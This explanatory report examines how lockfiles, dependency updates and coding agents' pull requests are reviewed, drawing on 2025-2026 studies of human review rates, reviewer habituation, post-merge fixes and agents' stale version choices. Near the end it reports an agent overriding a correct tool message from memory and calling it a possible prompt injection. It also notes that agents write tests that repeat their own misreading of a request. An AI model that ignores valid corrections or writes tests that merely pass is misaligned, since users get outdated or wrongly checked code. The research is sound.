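Suppose the ferry project's retry library depends on a timer package and a logging package, and the logging package depends on one package for dates and another for colours. When the developer adds the retry library to the manifest, npm finds its dependencies, then their dependencies, and so on until it has them all. One new manifest line has brought in five packages. At 15 lines per package, roughly the rate in the ferry pull request, the lockfile grows by 75 lines.

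Real projects usually have far more packages. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) examined 10,000 popular GitHub projects that use npm. The medians were 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, or 23 direct and 848 transitive including packages used only during development.

Updating one package can also require updates to others. If a new version of the retry library needs a newer logging package, and that needs a newer date package, all three lockfile entries change. Microsoft's *Dependency review* warns developers that updating one dependency can produce more changes than they expected.

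Some lockfile changes have nothing to do with the edit. If a developer deletes the lockfile and regenerates it, npm generally picks the newest version that each range in the manifests allows. One of the 15 developers interviewed for *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) said that people usually deal with stale installations this way.

### What a lockfile entry records

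Gamage and colleagues give an example from Modelina, an open-source tool. Its manifest accepts any version of one package from 11.1.0 up to the next major release. The lockfile entry records the version npm chose (11.1.1), the download URL, a checksum, and the package's own dependencies.

A checksum is a short string calculated from the contents of a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different checksum. npm recalculates the checksum at each later installation and reports an error if it doesn't match the one in the lockfile. A match proves that the file is the one named in the lockfile, but not that it is safe. If the release was malicious when npm first recorded it, the checksum will match every time, whether a developer, a dependency bot or a coding agent chose that version.

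Schmid, Lundell and colleagues (2025), in *Maven-Lockfile*, tested such a check on a Java project. They repackaged one of its dependencies, changing only the timestamps inside the file, and their tool reported the mismatch. The project's tests still passed, since the code was the same. Schmid and colleagues also note that a checksum calculated from a downloaded copy can't reveal tampering that happened before the download, and that one supplied by the package repository is only as trustworthy as the repository.

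Package managers, the tools that install dependencies, differ in what they record and how strictly they apply it. Gamage and colleagues compared seven of them and counted how many of 4,859 active GitHub projects stored a lockfile alongside their code.

| Package manager | Records checksums | Default response if lockfile and manifest conflict | Projects storing its lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Yes | Changes the lockfile | 53% |
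| pnpm (JavaScript) | Yes | Changes the lockfile | 36% |
| Cargo (Rust) | Yes | Changes the lockfile | 71% |
| Pipenv (Python) | Yes | Changes the lockfile | 86% |
| Poetry (Python) | Yes | Stops | 84% |
| Gradle (Java) | No | Stops | 1% |
| Go | Yes, in a separate file | Stops | Almost 100% |

The npm and pnpm figures are shares of the same 1,916 JavaScript projects, so about 89% of them stored an npm or pnpm lockfile. The Pipenv figure comes from only 29 projects.

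If the ferry project's manifest and lockfile conflict, the ordinary `npm install` command quietly picks new versions, so the project may end up with packages that no reviewer saw listed. A stricter command, `npm ci`, stops instead.

### Who reads the lockfile?

Gamage and colleagues interviewed five JavaScript developers, and all five found lockfiles too long and hard to read. npm makes them longer by copying in details such as each package's licence and funding information. Python developers had similar complaints. One said he didn't necessarily "get a lot of value out of reviewing the diff", and another was much more likely to review the manifest than the lockfile.

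None of the Rust or Go developers complained about readability. One Go developer said his list of dependencies usually fits on one screen, which is easier to achieve because Go keeps the checksums elsewhere. The contrast is plausible, but it rests on six Rust and Go developers, and 14 of the study's 15 interviews came from 59 invitations.

Most of the developers who store lockfiles said they review package names, addresses, versions and the number of indirect dependencies. None looked at the checksums, which is sensible because a person can't judge a checksum by eye and the package manager compares it anyway. Two Rust developers had a better method than reading, which was to repeat the contributor's dependency change on their own machines and see whether it produced the same lockfile. This can reveal an unexplained entry, though it doesn't involve reading any package's code.

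GitHub also discourages reviewers from reading some lockfiles, because by default it hides changes to files marked as generated until someone opens them. It identifies these files with a library called Linguist. The library's code, shown in RubyDoc.info's *Class: Linguist::Generated*, lists the lockfiles of npm, pnpm, Cargo, Poetry and Pipenv, but not those of Go or Gradle. GitHub therefore hides Rust lockfiles, even though the Rust developers in the interviews had no trouble reading them.

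Projects can override these defaults, and opinion on them has shifted. In *Syntax highlighting for deno.lock*, a contributor adding support for the lockfile of Deno, a JavaScript tool, suggested that the community could later have it marked as generated. The library now does so, and a comment in its code describes Deno lockfiles as "not meant for humans in pull requests". Bun, another JavaScript tool, has replaced its binary lockfile with a text format that people can read and compare.

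GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* recommends a view called dependency review as an alternative to the hidden text. It summarises which packages a pull request adds, removes or updates. Microsoft notes that it also flags versions with known vulnerabilities. This is probably more useful to most reviewers than 300 lines of lockfile, but they have to open it separately.

This evidence suggests that lockfiles get little human checking. But none of these studies recorded how often reviewers open a lockfile's changes or how long they spend on them, and none planted an error in one to see who would find it. The question has some practical importance because researchers have publicly described ways to tamper with lockfiles that a hurried reviewer could miss.

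### Did anyone review the code inside the packages?

The ferry project's developers might reasonably skip reading the retry library's code if its maintainers had reviewed it. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) measured how often packages get such review. They built a tool called Depdive and ran it on up to ten recent updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four package registries: npm, Crates.io for Rust, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby.

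Depdive downloads the old and new versions of a package and compares them with its public GitHub repository. It sets aside anything in the package that it can't find in the repository, and traces each remaining changed line to the commit that made the change. A commit counts as reviewed if GitHub or another review tool shows a review, or if someone other than the author merged or committed it. Coverage is the share of traced changes that come from reviewed commits.

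| Registry | Median coverage per update | Updates with no reviewed changes | Updates containing files absent from the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 5.9% | 48.9% | 34.7% |
| Crates.io | 42.9% | 32.9% | 1.9% |
| PyPI | 52.7% | 30.0% | 34.3% |
| RubyGems | 31.0% | 31.3% | 6.0% |

Across all four registries, median coverage was 27.2%, and 11% of updates were fully reviewed. The median update changed 51 lines, so at median coverage a second person would have reviewed about 14 of them. 9% of packages had full coverage in every update examined, while about 30% had none in any.

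The definition of review is generous. About 40% of the commits counted as reviewed qualified only because a different account had merged or committed them, which doesn't show that anyone read the code. In other respects the figures may be too low, because Depdive can't detect reviews outside GitHub and the tools it checks. It also failed on 26% of the selected updates, mostly because the repository didn't label its releases. The data are from late 2021, before coding agents were common.

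The npm figure is the least certain. Many npm packages contain JavaScript generated from source code in another language, so Depdive could trace only the other files, sometimes just the manifest. Coverage was still only 6.1% among npm updates where every file was also in the repository, but that subset may leave out packages from large organisations that review most of their changes.

When Imtiaz and Williams sent package maintainers an analysis of one of their updates, 80 of the 96 who replied agreed with it at least partly. The most common objection, from 15 maintainers, was that the unreviewed changes affected only files such as manifests, CI scripts and documentation, which they thought shouldn't count. Imtiaz and Williams reply that attackers have used manifests to bring in malicious packages. The objection also suggests that maintainers of popular packages, like the projects that depend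 on them, check these kinds of file lightly.

A developer who reads every change to the retry library on GitHub may still install code that never appeared there. About 20% of updates included at least one file missing from the repository, though most of these files were apparently harmless. In npm packages, 89% of them were JavaScript or related files that a build tool had probably produced. In Python packages, 46% were machine-generated header files, which describe code written in C or C++, and 7% were compiled programs, which are hard for people to read. Some of the files had probably only moved to a different folder, which Depdive would have counted as missing. But a reviewer has to trace a generated file back to its source to establish that it is harmless, and its presence in a popular package isn't sufficient evidence.

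### Does pinning versions help?

Security guides often advise projects to "pin" their dependencies by naming one exact version in the manifest instead of a range. That way, a malicious release can't enter the project automatically by falling within the range. In a survey of 17 experts and 134 developers cited in *Pinning Is Futile*, pinning ranked among the three best safeguards against supply chain attacks relative to cost.

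He, Vasilescu and Kästner object that a project can pin only its direct dependencies this way. The ferry project can name an exact version of the retry library, but the library's own manifest may still accept a range of logging packages. To measure the effect, the researchers took the 10,000 GitHub projects and 10,000 npm packages, and copied each manifest with exact versions in place of version ranges. They then had npm work out what the original and the copy would each have installed at five dates over a year.

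The researchers measured exposure to malicious updates by counting the links between packages that accepted a range of versions. Pinning hardly changed the average count, which fell from 432 to 428. But the average number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 6.0 to 8.8, and the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7.

In large projects, pinning could even increase exposure. Suppose the ferry project accepts any version of a date package from 2.1.0 up to the next major version, and its logging package accepts any from 2.2.0. npm can install one copy, version 2.4.0, for both. If the developers pin the date package at 2.1.0, npm has to install 2.1.0 for the project and 2.4.0 for the logging package. Each copy may bring in its own dependencies, with their own version ranges.

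In the researchers' model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of such links by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n), where n is the number of packages in the project's dependency tree. That means about 17% fewer links for 50 packages (−0.19) and about 6% more for 1,000 packages (+0.06). The researchers estimate that the effect switches from fewer links to more at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had trees at least that large. This threshold is rough because the model compares trees of equal size, and pinning can itself make a tree larger.

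"Futile" is too strong a word, because the number of updates that npm would have installed automatically fell by 18% on average, from 30.3 to 24.9. He, Vasilescu and Kästner use that count to estimate the risk of software breaking, but it is also relevant to security because a malicious release arrives as an update too. They assume that nobody updates a pinned version by hand all year. A project that uses Dependabot would have fewer outdated packages, though its developers would have to handle the extra pull requests.

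The researchers recommend that applications store a lockfile rather than let versions change freely. A lockfile also fixes the transitive dependencies, and 44% of the GitHub projects in their data stored one. Pinning is therefore sound advice for an application if it means using a lockfile and an install command that uses the locked versions. Replacing ranges in the manifest achieves much less. Libraries are harder to protect, because npm doesn't pass a library's lockfile on to the projects that use it. In Gamage and colleagues' interviews, four of the six developers who didn't store lockfiles gave this kind of reason.

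A lockfile keeps a new release out only until someone updates the lockfile, and someone must then judge the new code. He, Vasilescu and Kästner suggest concentrating that work in a few important packages. In their simulation, an attack on one of npm's 1,000 most influential packages reached 1.93% of npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update, that share fell by 30%. It fell by 76% with a change to npm that also let these maintainers pass the versions of their transitive dependencies on to users. Both results assume that these maintainers review each update immediately and recognise every malicious one.

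## Do people review agent-written changes less closely than human-written ones?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. Someone can approve a result without reading the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

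Coding agents are common even outside the companies that build them, though those companies probably use them more than most. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. That is about 40 times as many as Dependabot opened in the 30-day period that Star History counted. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

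If people have about as much time for reviewing as before, they must have less time for each change on average. Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers' work, compared each customer's periods of lightest and heaviest AI use and reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review. But a shortage of time could make people review all code less closely, so researchers have to compare agent-written changes with human-written ones to find out whether the agents' changes get less care.

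### Comparing changes in the same projects

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found no recorded review of any kind for 61.38% of them. Only AI reviewers had handled another 22.7%, and people had taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. About 84% therefore had no recorded human review, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly cite 61.38% as that share.

These figures include no human-written changes, so they don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. AIDev has human-written pull requests from only some of its projects. When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within those projects, the difference in human participation almost disappeared.

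| In projects with both kinds of author | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Some recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person took part | 30.1% (2,896) | 30.8% (1,718) |
| Only people took part, as a share of those with a review | 8.08% | 25.21% |

The low overall figure comes from the other projects. Subtracting the shared projects from the total leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests. About 74% of these had no recorded review, and only 10% had any human participation. The data don't show how those projects treat human-written changes. Many could have a single developer and nobody else to review changes.

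Restricting the comparison to shared projects removes this problem, but agents and people may still do different work within a project. Duma and colleagues didn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes, or separate authors who can merge their own changes from those who need someone else to do it.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) made that last distinction in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, using merged pull requests from June and July 2025. When the contributor was an outsider without permission to merge, people reviewed 63.6% of agent-written changes and 82.7% of human-written ones. The researchers report this as 63.7% lower odds, which is a difference of 19 percentage points in the share reviewed. Some of the difference may reflect which projects the agents worked in, because the researchers matched pull requests on characteristics such as programming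 language but not on the project itself.

Bodkin and colleagues' analysis of leading open-source AI projects has the most recent figures, which run to June 2026. It also found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than human-written ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap in how often people take part in review ranges from almost nothing to 19 points, depending on which projects and authors the researchers compare.

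The studies' findings are more consistent about what people do once they take part in a review. In the shared projects that Duma and colleagues studied, 26% of the human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Apart from these instructions and other commands to automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones.

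That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a developer can read code carefully and then respond with an instruction. Suppose a developer on the ferry project reads an agent's retry code, notices that it waits too long between attempts, and tells the agent to shorten the delay. She has found a defect, but her comment counts as steering the agent. The remaining comments also include bare approvals such as "lgtm".

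Two other findings suggest that people sometimes put more effort into reviewing agents' changes. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests from Python projects with the same number of human-written ones. The agent-written pull requests averaged 2.24 comments, compared with 1.54 for the human-written ones. The median was one comment for both, so a few long discussions seem to account for the higher average.

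More discussion may mean only that there was more to correct. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) modelled what predicts whether a pull request is merged. Each additional reviewer comment went with 2.7% higher odds of merging for a human-written pull request, but 2.8% lower odds for an agent-written one. A comment seems more likely to be a sign of a problem on an agent's change than on a colleague's, where it often means that somebody is interested in getting the change merged.

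### Who counts as the reviewer?

A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result can count as either the change's author or its reviewer. The table shows Agarwal and colleagues' findings for merged pull requests in the average project.

| People in the review discussion | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
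| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the developer who invoked it is an independent reviewer. Independent review of agent-written changes is then 65.5%, the sum of the last three rows, compared with 48% for human-written changes, where only the last two rows count. But if the agent is only a tool, the developer is reviewing her own work, and independent review of agent-written changes falls to 25.4%, about half the human figure.

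Each view is right about some of the purposes of review. A developer who didn't write the retry code can notice a faulty loop much as a colleague would. But she wrote the request, and if she forgot to mention that the ferry company blocks anyone who contacts its server too often, she is unlikely to notice that the code ignores the limit. She is also the only person who knows the code unless a colleague reviews it too. It makes more sense to treat her as the author when the purpose of review is to spread knowledge or to make sure that nobody can change the program alone.

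Agent-written changes are also more often merged without anyone else's involvement. Among merged pull requests, Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter did the merging in 77.51% of agent-written cases, compared with 57.63% of human-written ones. In most of the agent-written cases the submitter was probably a developer, since OpenAI's Codex, which produced most of the agent-written pull requests in AIDev, works through the developer's own account.

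*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that a developer can read and correct a change in her conversation with the agent before a pull request exists. The public record doesn't show this review, so it understates how much developers read of what their own agents write. It is less likely to miss review by a second person, who would normally first see the change in the pull request.

When Agarwal and colleagues pooled all the merged pull requests, the share of agent-written ones with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed at about 14%. (The 34.5% in the table is an average across projects for the whole period.) The typical agent-written change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the time for human-written changes rose from about five hours to eight.

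Agarwal and colleagues found that review by a second person grew much less over the same period. Most of the improvement came from reviewing changes that would previously have had no review, rather than from more people joining each review.

Projects that merged changes without review also did so more often for some types of agent-written change than for others. They left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for continuous integration. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that developers decide which agent-written changes to review by how risky they seem.

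An agent that misinterprets a request can write the same mistake into the code and its test. If the ferry project's agent wrongly makes the service give up after two attempts, it may also write a test that expects two, and the test will pass. Reviewers comment less on tests than on other code, even when people write them, and tests may seem safe because they don't run in the finished product.

### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

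Reviewers may become less careful with agent-written changes after approving many of them without trouble, a decline called habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and combined the results for all 400 people. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

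The change is largest between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Between the first and second halves, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

These are also percentages of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer on GitHub can submit several reviews of one pull request, and more than half of the reviews in the study neither approved the pull request nor requested changes. If a reviewer comments twice on each pull request before approving it, one in three of his reviews is an approval. If he later comments only once before approving, the rate rises to one in two, although he still approves every pull request. Part of the increase could therefore come from shorter discussions rather than from reviewers accepting changes they would once have turned down.

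Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. One is earned trust, meaning that reviewers learn from good results that they can reasonably approve more. The agents' code may also have improved, because the agents received updates during 2025. To test this, the researchers fitted a separate model for 343 of the reviewers that predicted approval from both the reviewer's experience and the calendar date. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which suggests that the reviewers had changed rather than the agents.

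This test is weaker than it sounds. A person's experience only grows over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date, and the median reviewer had submitted just 17 reviews. Experience can also improve the code itself, since a developer who has used an agent for months may give it clearer instructions and avoid tasks it does badly. The researchers found that the pull requests hadn't become smaller, but a change can get easier to review without getting shorter.

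Yu and colleagues argue against earned trust mainly on the grounds that comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. Yu and colleagues expected reviewers who had merely come to trust agents to keep inspecting the code as closely as before. But a careful reviewer also has less to comment on if the code has fewer faults, and people usually write less when they approve a change than when they ask for another version. Comments would therefore probably fall as approvals rose whichever explanation is right.

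Workload is another possible explanation. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half, which could mean a backlog was building up. However, the length of the wait had almost no relationship with whether the reviewer approved.

Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects are also evidence that workload isn't the whole explanation. They fell from 37.8% of reviews in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent-written ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. If overwork had made reviewers approve changes more readily regardless of who wrote them, both rates should have risen. Reviewers may still have saved time mainly on agents' changes, in which case workload and one of the other two explanations would both apply.

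Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation for rising approvals. Approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, so improvements to a single product can't explain the pattern. But the rise could also reflect earned trust, since several agents may have improved at once. The study can't distinguish the two explanations because it didn't measure faults in the code, so it couldn't show whether reviewers were missing faults they would once have caught.

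In the 3,100 documents that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some developers say they approve AI-written code quickly because it looks polished, and others say they read every line because they distrust it. Participants in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, but they hadn't just spent months approving such code without incident, so the result may not apply to reviewers who have.

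### What reviewers' comments reveal

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up to the June study, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether habituated reviewers write emptier comments. They applied four measures to 10,104 comments by the reviewers from that study: how varied the vocabulary is, how predictable the words are, how often comments refer to specific code, and whether they ask for something to be done. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience.

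The comments didn't get shorter either, averaging 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The June study had found 28% fewer words per review, almost entirely because people wrote fewer comments.

If reviewers had begun to skim everything, their comments would probably have become vaguer. The results fit better with reviewers still reading some changes closely but approving others with little scrutiny, or reading as carefully as before and finding fewer problems. A general decline in care is still possible, because half of the comments were 11 words or shorter, and a change in style would be hard to detect in comments that short.

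A more sensitive method did detect a change. It used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings got similar numbers. Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but the change had no common direction across reviewers. A reviewer who moved to a different part of the project would show the same kind of change without becoming less careful.

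Changes in reviewers' comments also wouldn't be much use for spotting habituated reviewers. The researchers trained a program to recognise comments from the second half of a person's history. It scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while guessing "second half" every time scored 0.71. Approval rates also tended to change before the technical level of the comments did, so a project that watched for vaguer comments would probably notice habituation too late.

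### How coverage can rise while depth falls

Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work received more review over time, while *Habituation at the Gate*, by Yu and colleagues, found that it received less scrutiny. Agarwal and colleagues describe the two trends as opposites, but both can be true.

The two studies overlap for only about three months. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when a large share of agent-written changes were still being merged without review, and most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found came later. Yu and colleagues also looked only at reviews that took place, so their results leave out unreviewed changes, while Agarwal and colleagues counted how many merged changes had any human review, however brief.

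Suppose a project merges 100 agent-written changes in one month, and people review 50 of them, leaving four comments on each. Several months later, they review 88 out of 100, leaving two comments on each. A larger share of changes is now reviewed, but the total number of comments has fallen from 200 to 176. This could happen if the project began requiring an approval for every change without giving anyone more time to review.

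Other measures of review depth suggest something similar. Over the whole period Agarwal and colleagues studied, 50.2% of agent-written pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. Heavy discussion, meaning more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines, was also less common for agent-written changes (27.8%) than for human-written ones (34.5%).

In the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, human comments per line had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-written pull requests and 46% for the rest. The rate fell by more than half for both groups, so most of the decline can't be due to reviewers treating agents' changes differently. Some of the other pull requests probably contained unlabelled AI-written code. Longer changes would also lower the rate, even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each one.

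By early 2026, people in the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied were reviewing agent-written changes about as often as human-written ones. But reviews of agent-written changes involved fewer people and less discussion, and often the only reviewer was the developer who had asked for the change. There is much weaker evidence that individual reviewers became careless.

### Did the lighter review let more mistakes through?

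Lighter review of agents' changes would be reasonable if those changes, once merged, caused no more problems than people's. Three studies from 2026 tracked changes after they were merged, and each used a different indicator of problems.

For each merged pull request, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched the next 30 days for another one in the same project that was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change all the time, such as lockfiles. They then used an AI model to check whether the later change repaired the earlier one. A researcher reviewed a sample of the fixes the model identified and found that about 90% were correct, for agents and people alike.

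By this measure, 3.68% of 2,012 merged agent-written changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The extra fixes may not all reflect worse code. Of the fixes to agent-written changes, 69.6% were written by the same agent that made the change, and developers with an agent at hand may repair small faults that others would leave alone.

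In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted how often changes were later reverted, or undone. Within 90 days, 11.5% of human-written changes had apparently been reverted. The rate was lower for Codex, at 6.1%, and higher for Devin, at 14.5%. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close enough to the human rate that the differences could be chance.

Codex's work also had the least recorded review of any agent's, with review records for only 5.4% of its pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. This is weak evidence that reviewers were right to leave Codex alone, because the comparison has the same weakness as Duma and colleagues' overall figure. The human-written changes came from 810 projects that also used agents, while most of the Codex changes came from other projects, where developers may have been less likely to revisit any code. The method could also count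 a revert of someone else's change to the same file. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes of the five agents, at 5.5%.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "crash" in the commit message, then used a program to find the earlier commits that had introduced the faulty lines. Agent-written changes were slightly less likely than human-written ones to contain a commit the program flagged, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. An earlier evaluation of the program found that only 39% of the commits it flagged were responsible for the bug. With that many errors in both groups, a modest difference between agents and people would be hard to detect.

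None of these studies found that agents' changes caused serious trouble much more often than human-written ones. Kraishan also searched the code added in pull requests, whether or not they were merged, for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agent-written pull requests and 4.6% of human-written ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was about eight times as long as the others.

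It is harder to tell whether more review would have prevented the problems. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues pooled all the agent-written changes, the ones that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and had less review activity. Within a single project, however, a pull request with ten times as much review activity as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and time under review made no clear difference. Difficult changes probably get more discussion and contain more mistakes, as Rahman and colleagues' data on comments and later bug fixes also suggested.

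The figures for follow-up fixes, reverts and traced bugs also cover only code that projects chose to merge. Reviewers had already rejected or corrected some of the agents' worst work, so similar results after merging don't mean it would be safe to stop reviewing agents' code. Developers may also have given agents easier tasks. Almost all the changes date from 2025, and agents can now take on much larger tasks, which could make their work either more or less reliable than these figures suggest.

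Follow-up fixes, reverts and traced bugs all depend on somebody noticing a problem. That works reasonably well for a broken feature, because users complain, but badly for a test that checks too little, because the test keeps passing and nobody has a reason to look at it again. The results therefore give some support for lighter review of routine changes to ordinary code, but very little for leaving 69% of agent-written test changes unreviewed.

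## What happens when agents change dependencies and build pipelines?

Coding agents edit dependency manifests and CI files as well as source code. Mistakes in these files can go unnoticed, just as weak tests can, because the software still works. Several studies from 2026 examine how well agents make these changes and how often anyone checks them.

### Vulnerable versions

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) searched the manifests in 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev and found 53,277 dependency changes. About 45% added a dependency, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version. For each addition or version change, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a publicly known vulnerability when the pull request opened.

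| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of those, a patched release already existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of those, the fix required a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |

Agents could usually have avoided the vulnerability by choosing a different version, and people could have done so almost as often. The difference in the last row is larger. A developer who has to move to a new major version to fix the vulnerability may need to rewrite part of the project.

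Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and people were doing similar work, and their figures suggest they weren't. The human-written pull requests fixed 1,975 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 659, while the agent-written ones fixed 826 and introduced 924. People made more than twice as many fixes in only 6,618 pull requests, so some people were probably updating dependencies to remove vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities people introduced were also more often rated critical (23.3%, compared with 12% for agents).

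### How often do agents add a dependency?

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that only 345 of 26,760 agent-written pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency. The previous study also used AIDev but found that agents added about 24,000 dependencies, and the two results are hard to reconcile.

The figures differ partly because the 1.3% counts pull requests, and one pull request can add many dependencies. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies in total, often because the agent was setting up a whole new project. Twist and Zhang also covered only four languages and left out updates and removals. But 24,000 is still about eleven times 2,128, and that gap seems too large for the choice of languages to explain.

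Their program may also have missed many additions, so the true share is probably well above 1.3%. It checked only the lines that each pull request added. In a C# manifest, a line that adds a dependency is labelled as a package reference, but in a JavaScript manifest, a package name and version look like any other setting unless the heading above them is also visible. The program found new dependencies in 6.1% of C# pull requests but in only nine of 7,480 for JavaScript and TypeScript. Those nine added more than ten dependencies each on average, as expected if the program mainly detected entirely new manifests.

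Twist and Zhang suggest that agents avoid new dependencies because they have trouble installing packages and resolving conflicts between them. That may be less true of newer agents. Projects merged 57.4% of the pull requests that added dependencies, compared with 72.5% of all pull requests in the study. There is therefore no sign that reviewers accept new dependencies more readily than other changes.

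### Versions recalled from memory

If the fix for a vulnerability is a major version away, the agent probably chose an old release. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) suggests that agents sometimes make such choices because they enter a version number memorized during training.

The researchers wrote 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems. They ran each task three times with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The prompts asked for a feature and didn't mention dependencies. They counted a version as stale if the agent's entry in the manifest ruled out the latest release. When the agents used the expected package, Opus chose a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

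Neither agent chose a stale version in any npm or PyPI run. They mostly added those packages with a command that finds the latest release. GitHub Actions has no such command. Its reusable components, called actions, are dependencies too, but developers name them directly in the CI file. Both agents typed the versions from memory, and each chose stale versions in all 30 of its GitHub Actions runs. For example, they chose version 4 of the action that fetches a project's code when the latest was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

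A reviewer is unlikely to catch this by reading the change, because version 4 looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that version 7 exists.

A stale version isn't necessarily a bad one. Sharma and colleagues didn't check whether the stale versions had known vulnerabilities, and some of the choices were deliberate. In one task, both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language because the project had to run on Java 7. Using the latest release also carries a risk, because nobody has had much time to find malicious code in it.

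YUL, the researchers' tool for preventing stale choices, looks up each dependency an agent tries to add, blocks outdated versions and gives the agent the latest one. With YUL installed, Opus ended on the latest release in 93% of the runs where it had first chosen a stale version, and DeepSeek in 96%. DeepSeek sometimes relied on its memory over the correction, reasoning in one GitHub Actions run that "v7 doesn't exist". In nine of its 30 GitHub Actions runs, including that one, its reasoning treated the message as a possible prompt injection, meaning text planted to make an AI system do something its user didn't ask for.

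### Do projects accept agents' changes to CI files?

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that 2,383 of the agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset, about 7%, changed a CI file. Projects merged 67.77% of these and 71.80% of the others. Merge rates differed much more between agents.

| Agent | Merged when a CI file changed | Merged otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% |
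| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% |
| Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% |

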